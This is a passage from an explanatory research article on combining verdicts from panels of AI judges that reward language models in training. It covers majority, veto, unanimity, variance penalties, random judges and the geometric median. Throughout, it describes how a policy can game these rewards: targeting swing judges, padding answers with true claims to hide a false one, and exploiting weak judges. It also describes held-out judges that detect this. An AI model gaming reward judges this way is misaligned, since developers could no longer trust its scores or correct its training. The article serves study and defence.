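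None of these changes helps when voters can't tell that an answer is wrong. In July 2026, Arena therefore added an optional ranking that gives 25% of the weight to factual accuracy. Automated agents checked more than two million claims from real conversations. Accuracy and voter preference were only weakly related, and most of the models that voters liked best scored lower as accuracy counted for more. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Later that month, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site also began using reward models based on past votes to rank models, and these could miss the same errors that voters miss.

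A policy could also exploit the accuracy check's own aggregation rule. The check compares answers by the average probability that their claims are true, so adding safe claims can offset a false one. An answer with one false claim in five is 80% accurate, and adding five obvious truths raises this to 90% without correcting the error. Arena relies on preference votes to penalize unhelpful answers, but notes that voters may prefer a long answer with many facts because it seems comprehensive.

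## Which aggregation rules resist targeting, and at what cost?

No aggregation rule stops targeting altogether or corrects an error that every judge makes. With five judges, a response needs three approvals under majority rule, four if two rejections are enough to veto it, and five under unanimity, so stricter rules leave the policy less room to neglect a judge. But under a strict rule, a faulty judge can block good responses, and the policy has fewer passing responses to learn from.

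### Eight rules and five judges

The table uses the five judges from the earlier examples, who approve a response with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The third column assumes a bad response that all five should reject. The last column shows how often eight responses all get the same reward. When they do, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026).

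| Rule | Whom it pays most to win over | Judges a bad response must mislead | Effect of one judge who always rejects | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of pass votes | the undecided judge | no threshold; each adds 20% of the reward | lowers all rewards equally, so changes nothing | 0.2% |
| Majority | the swing judge | 3 | three of the other four must approve | 0.8% |
| Median or geometric median of scores | the judge in the middle | 3 | the second-lowest of the other four scores decides | few, if scores are fine-grained |
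| Unanimity | the most resistant judges | 5 | nothing passes | 97% |
| Veto by any two judges | the undecided and resistant judges, about equally | 4 | the other four must all approve | 50% |
| Mean minus variance of pass votes | the undecided judge, then the resistant ones | no threshold; three earn 36% of the reward | caps the reward at 64% | 0.2% |
| All-or-nothing groups of three and two | the last holdout in a group | 2 or 3 for part of the reward, 5 for all of it | its group earns nothing | 1% to 34%, depending on the grouping |
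| One judge drawn at random per response | the undecided judge | no threshold; each adds a 20% chance | fails a fifth of responses at random | 0.8%, but with much more noise |

If any two of the five judges can veto an output, the policy needs four approvals, compared with three under majority rule. Suppose training has raised the first three judges' approval probabilities to 0.99. A unit of effort on a resistant judge then adds only 0.0024 to the expected reward under majority rule, but 0.079 under the veto. The policy therefore still gains from targeting a fourth judge, though it can ignore the fifth.

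Under unanimity, no judge can be ignored, but the policy rarely produces a response that passes. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same difficulty on problems with checkable answers, where the training signal is weak if every attempt succeeds or none does. The model's developers reselect the training problems between stages to match the policy's current ability. A developer using unanimity could likewise keep only prompts on which some responses already satisfy all five judges. However, this would drop the prompts on which a resistant judge never approves, where that judge is most likely to be neglected.

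Taking the minimum of numerical scores instead of requiring five pass votes also restores some signal, because the reward rises when the lowest score goes from 2 to 3. That signal is still lost if one judge gives every response the same very low score.

With all-or-nothing groups, as in ProRubric, passing one group can still make up for failing another. In the table's example, a policy can ignore the group of two and still earn 60% of the reward.

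### What a disagreement penalty does

If a share p of the judges approve, the mean of their votes is p and the variance is p(1 − p). Subtracting λ times the variance gives

p − λp(1 − p)

With λ = 1, this simplifies to p². The first of five approvals is then worth 4% of the full reward and the last is worth 36%, so the penalty acts like a soft unanimity rule. The undecided judge is still the best one to target, at least at first, with a return on effort of 0.050, compared with 0.021 for a resistant judge and 0.015 for a friendly one.

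With numerical scores, the variance penalty can reward a policy for making its response worse. Raising one judge's score lowers the total whenever that score is already more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. For example, if λ = 0.5 and response B has scores of 9, 9 and 1, its mean is 6.33 and its variance is 14.22, so its total is −0.78. If the policy makes the response slightly worse, so that the first two judges each give it 8 and the third still gives it 1, the total rises to 0.22. Even so, a variance penalty did reduce overoptimization in the reward-model experiments described earlier.

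### Drawing one judge at random

A policy can still target particular judges when it doesn't know who will score its response. If one of m judges, drawn at random, scores each response, each judge's score counts with probability 1/m, so the expected reward is the mean of the judges' scores, as it was earlier for pass votes. A random draw removes thresholds, because each judge's approval adds the same amount whatever the others decide, but high scores from some judges can still compensate for a low score from another. Response C, which the judges score 10, 10 and 4, earns 8 on average, more than response A, with 7, 7 and 7.

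The draw also adds noise. In the five-judge example, it raises the variance of the reward from 0.024 under the mean of pass votes to 0.25. Estimating the average equally well then takes roughly ten times as many responses, so the developer pays for about twice as many judge calls, even though each response needs only one instead of five.

Much of this noise comes from comparing responses that different judges scored. Drawing one judge for the whole group avoids such comparisons, but about 35% of groups of eight then have identical rewards, because a friendly judge often passes all eight responses and a resistant one often passes none. This also changes the incentives slightly under GRPO, which rescales the rewards by the spread of the drawn judge's scores. The effect is close to normalizing each judge's votes before adding them, so the undecided judge dominates less, but a gain from one judge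 can still make up for a loss from another.

The equivalence with the mean holds for expected reward, which best-of-n doesn't maximize. If one judge picks the winner, a response that misleads only that judge ties with a response that all five judges would approve. Under the mean, the second response scores higher because it gets five approvals and the first gets one.

In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) give an economic argument for keeping people uncertain about how they will be rewarded. In their model, an agent has two tasks and is the only one who knows which is easier, so the agent is inclined to concentrate on that one. A risk-averse agent who doesn't know which task will earn more concentrates less on the easier one, but bears more risk.

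The argument depends on risk aversion, and a policy trained to maximize expected reward has none. A developer could imitate risk aversion by rewarding −1/score instead of the score. The balanced response, A, then gets an average reward of −0.143, which is higher than C's −0.150. (The logarithm isn't curved enough to do this, and C still has the higher average under it.) But averaging −1/score over all the judges gives the same incentive without the noise, because the curve, not the random draw, discourages the policy from neglecting a judge.

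### How costly is compensation?

The mean and the random draw both let high scores on some rewards compensate for low scores on others, which can do substantial damage in practice. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* describes a math experiment that weighted accuracy, format and length rewards equally. Between steps 35 and 40, gains in format and length raised the total reward from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, even though accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. The drop in accuracy left few correct answers for GRPO to reinforce.

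The researchers then let the weights change during training. Their method raises the weight of a reward that is lagging behind the others, fluctuating or no longer improving. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the table gives averages over three math tests:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 25.6% | 56.4% |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7% | 70.2% | 69.3% |

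The two training runs differed only in how they weighted the rewards, so this is fairly direct evidence that an aggregation rule can discourage a policy from neglecting a reward. However, compliance on format and length was lower. On a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, accuracy was 18.6% with adaptive weights and 15.9% with fixed ones, with hardly any loss in the other two rewards.

Using the method on a panel of judges would be riskier than using it on the math rewards, which came from rules that check an answer reliably. A harsh and erratic judge's scores would also lag and fluctuate, so the method would give that judge more weight.

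### Breakdown points and the geometric median

Statisticians measure an estimate's resistance to faulty data by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the inputs that can move the estimate without limit when replaced with arbitrary values. Suppose four judges give a response 5 and a fifth gives it x. The mean is 4 + x/5, so it is 6 if x is 10 and 204 if x is 1,000. One of the five judges can move the mean without limit, so its breakdown point is 1/5. The median stays at 5 whatever x is. Moving it without limit takes three of the five judges, so its breakdown point is 3/5.

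Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, apply this idea to panels of AI judges. In their model, each judge usually gives scores that are correct on average, but sometimes gives a faulty score that could be anything. The mean's bias is each judge's fault rate times the distance between its faulty scores and the truth, averaged over the judges. If every judge gives a 10 to a response worth 5 one time in ten, the mean is 0.5 too high on average, and adding more judges like these doesn't help. The bias is unbounded if faulty scores can be arbitrarily far from the truth.

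The geometric median is a recommended aggregation rule and is useful when each judge scores several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. It treats each judge's scores as a point and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. The calculation starts from the mean, weights each judge by one divided by the distance between that judge's point and the current estimate, recomputes the weighted average and repeats. Judges far from the rest therefore lose influence. With only one score per judge, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

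Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open-weight judges, with 4 to 675 billion parameters, on 1,000 samples each from the HelpSteer 2 and UltraFeedback benchmarks and 100 from HelpSteer 3. They formed panels of three judges and replaced up to half of the individual scores with four kinds of simulated faults.

| Simulated fault | Geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|
| Zero on every attribute | typical error within 0.3 points |
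| The true scores flipped to the other end of the scale | typical error within 0.3 points |
| The lowest or highest possible score, at random, on each attribute | error about 19% lower for one panel at a 30% fault rate |
| Values far above the scale, some of them enormous | error up to 540 times lower |

The factor of 540 comes from HelpSteer 2, where scores run from 0 to 4. With 40% of scores corrupted, the typical error was about 4,951 for the mean and about 9.2 for the geometric median. A simple range check would have caught these corrupted scores, so the comparison is not very informative about a panel with a fixed scale. If scores must fall between 0 and 10, one judge of five can move the mean by at most 2 points.

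The 19% figure is more relevant because the faulty scores behind it stay within the scale. With those scores, a panel of three small judges had an error of 1.18 using the geometric median and about 1.45 using the mean. Taking the median of each attribute separately did about as well as the geometric median on the other three kinds of fault, but not on this one.

The protection reduced accuracy only slightly. Without simulated faults, the geometric median's error was typically 0.9% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. Some protection is also needed in practice, because judges sometimes return output that a program can't read and records as zero. This happened with 0.6% of scores on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, where it affected 33% of the smallest judge's scores.

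### When the misled judges are the majority

The guarantee for the geometric median assumes that the average fault rate is below one half. Acharya and colleagues point out that every rule needs this assumption, since a faulty majority can imitate any verdict. In their experiments, faults occur at random, independently of the response. But a policy's responses depend on what the judges have rewarded, so the assumption has to hold for the responses that optimization finds.

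Suppose five judges each approve 10% of bad responses and reject 10% of good ones, and all their errors are independent. The table shows the probability that at least one bad response passes when a developer draws one or a hundred of them.

| Rule | One bad response passes | At least one of 100 bad responses passes | A good response fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.86% | 58% | 0.86% |
| Veto by any two | 0.05% | 4.5% | 8.1% |
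| Unanimity | 0.001% | 0.1% | 41% |

A majority of the panel almost never misjudges a given response, but a search through 100 bad responses will probably find one that it does misjudge. The median has the same weakness, because three misled judges control it.

With three judges, a policy needs to mislead only two to win a majority. A bad response does this 2.8% of the time, and 94% of searches through 100 bad responses find at least one that does. Acharya and colleagues chose three judges because a fourth barely improved accuracy, which is sensible for scoring a fixed set of responses. In training, moving from three judges to five also raises the number that a policy must mislead from two to three.

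The table also overstates the benefit of strict rules, because real judges' errors are correlated. If 1% of bad responses mislead all five judges, a search through 100 bad responses will find at least one of these 63% of the time, and it will pass every rule in the table. Unanimity would then lose most of its advantage but still reject many good responses. Acharya and colleagues' own panels of three had only about 1.5 effective votes by their measure. This may partly explain why Afrin and Shihab found no rule clearly better than the mean when they picked the best of 32 math solutions.

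### Letting a minority veto

Strict rules are most attractive when judges rarely reject anything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge it. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models. Most of the judges recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

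Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each writer's feedback was valid. They compared a simple majority with a minority veto, under which four rejections out of 14 make an item invalid.

| Measure | Majority | Veto by 4 of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid feedback correctly rejected | 19.2% | 30.9% |
| Largest error in the estimated share | 4.8 points | 2.8 points |

The researchers calculated these figures after repairing many missing or misformatted verdicts. Before the repair, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points. The repair hardly changed the veto's results. A missing verdict can leave a response short of a majority, but it can't add to the rejections.

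The veto also approved 95.5% of valid feedback, so it wrongly rejected little of it. But its error in estimating the share of valid feedback makes the veto look more reliable than it is, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections partly cancel. About 7.5% of the labeled feedback was invalid. In a set of 1,000 items with that share, the veto would wrongly approve about 52 invalid items and wrongly reject about 42 valid ones, so its estimate would be off by only 1 point. The cancellation doesn't help in training, where every wrongly approved response earns a reward. In this example, the veto would reduce the invalid share only from 7.5% of all items to 5.5% of the approved ones.

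Even the strictest veto, which lets any one judge reject an item, wouldn't solve the problem, because 26% of the invalid items got past all 14 judges. This rule could also reject as much as 42% of the valid feedback, since the 14 judges unanimously accepted only about 58% of it.

The best number of vetoes depends on the judges, and a developer needs labeled examples to find it. Jain and colleagues used the same labels more effectively by estimating each judge's error rates and correcting for them. With labels for five writers, this reduced the largest error in the estimated share for the remaining writer to 1.2 points. The correction assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every writer, but training can break that assumption by teaching a policy to produce what the judge misses. The feedback in the study came from models that had not trained against these judges, so the results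 don't measure how well any of the rules would resist a policy that had.

### Five rules in a training loop

*EvoLM* used different aggregation rules during training, but to reward rubrics rather than to reward a policy's answers directly. One Qwen3-8B model alternates between learning to answer questions and learning to write rubrics. A rubric earns a reward if it leads the judges to score a recent answer above one from earlier in training, on the assumption that the recent answer is better. The researchers compared a single small judge with a panel of five, and combined the panel's verdicts in five ways. In the table, "margin" is the average difference between the two answers' scores.

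| Reward for writing rubrics | Accuracy of judgments made with the rubrics | Policy's average on 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| Average of scores | 37.9 | 67.3 |
| Majority vote | 42.7 | 66.2 |
| Share of votes, with a penalty for disagreement | 45.7 | 67.7 |
| Margin | 46.2 | 66.4 |
| Margin, with a bonus for agreement | 45.1 | 66.2 |

All five panels produced weaker policies than the single judge did. The researchers suggest that combining the judges' scores blurred the distinction between good and bad answers because the judges used the scale differently. The differences among the five rules are too small to rank them, because changing unrelated settings, such as how often training switched between the two tasks, also moved the policy's average by one or two points. The rule with the least accurate rubrics even produced the second-best policy.

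The accuracy column favors the single judge, because that same judge applied the rubrics in the test. When the larger OLMo-3-7B applied them to JudgeBench, a test of how well judges pick the better answer, the rubrics from the disagreement penalty scored 46.2, those from the single judge 40.2, and those from the two margin rules 38.0 and 31.1. A panel can therefore make rubrics more useful to other judges, but whether it does depends on the rule. These results measure accuracy and general ability. They don't show whether the model learned to write rubrics that suited some judges and neglected others, or how a policy would exploit each rule if the panel scored its answers.

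### Hidden judges and held-out checks

Some defences leave the aggregation rule alone and limit what the policy can learn about the judges. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training language models to use tools, draws the judge's instructions at random for each call so that a policy can't adapt to one fixed prompt. This is a design choice, not evidence that rotation works. As with random judges, training against rotating prompts is, on average, training against their mean, so a trick that works with one prompt in ten gets a tenth of the reward, and one that works with all of them still gets the full amount. The closest tested method is Rubric Dropout, which omits random criteria. It slowed the decline in quality but didn't prevent it.

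The evidence is better for keeping some judges out of training. Mahmoud and colleagues held out their panel of three frontier models, and Yang and colleagues held out a single stronger judge from another model family. Yang and colleagues look for a growing gap between the training judge's scores and the held-out judge's. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount changes the size of the gap but can't create or hide its growth.

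The training judge's scores can't replace the panel's. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training judge's scores peaked at or just before the end of training. In the two runs with a weak judge, the panel's scores had peaked much earlier. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge on medical prompts about as much as the 7-billion-parameter policy did.

A held-out judge detects an exploit only if the exploit fails on that judge. It doesn't correct the reward, so the developer still has to stop training or change something. Rentschler and Roberts found that known answers can both detect exploits and correct the reward.
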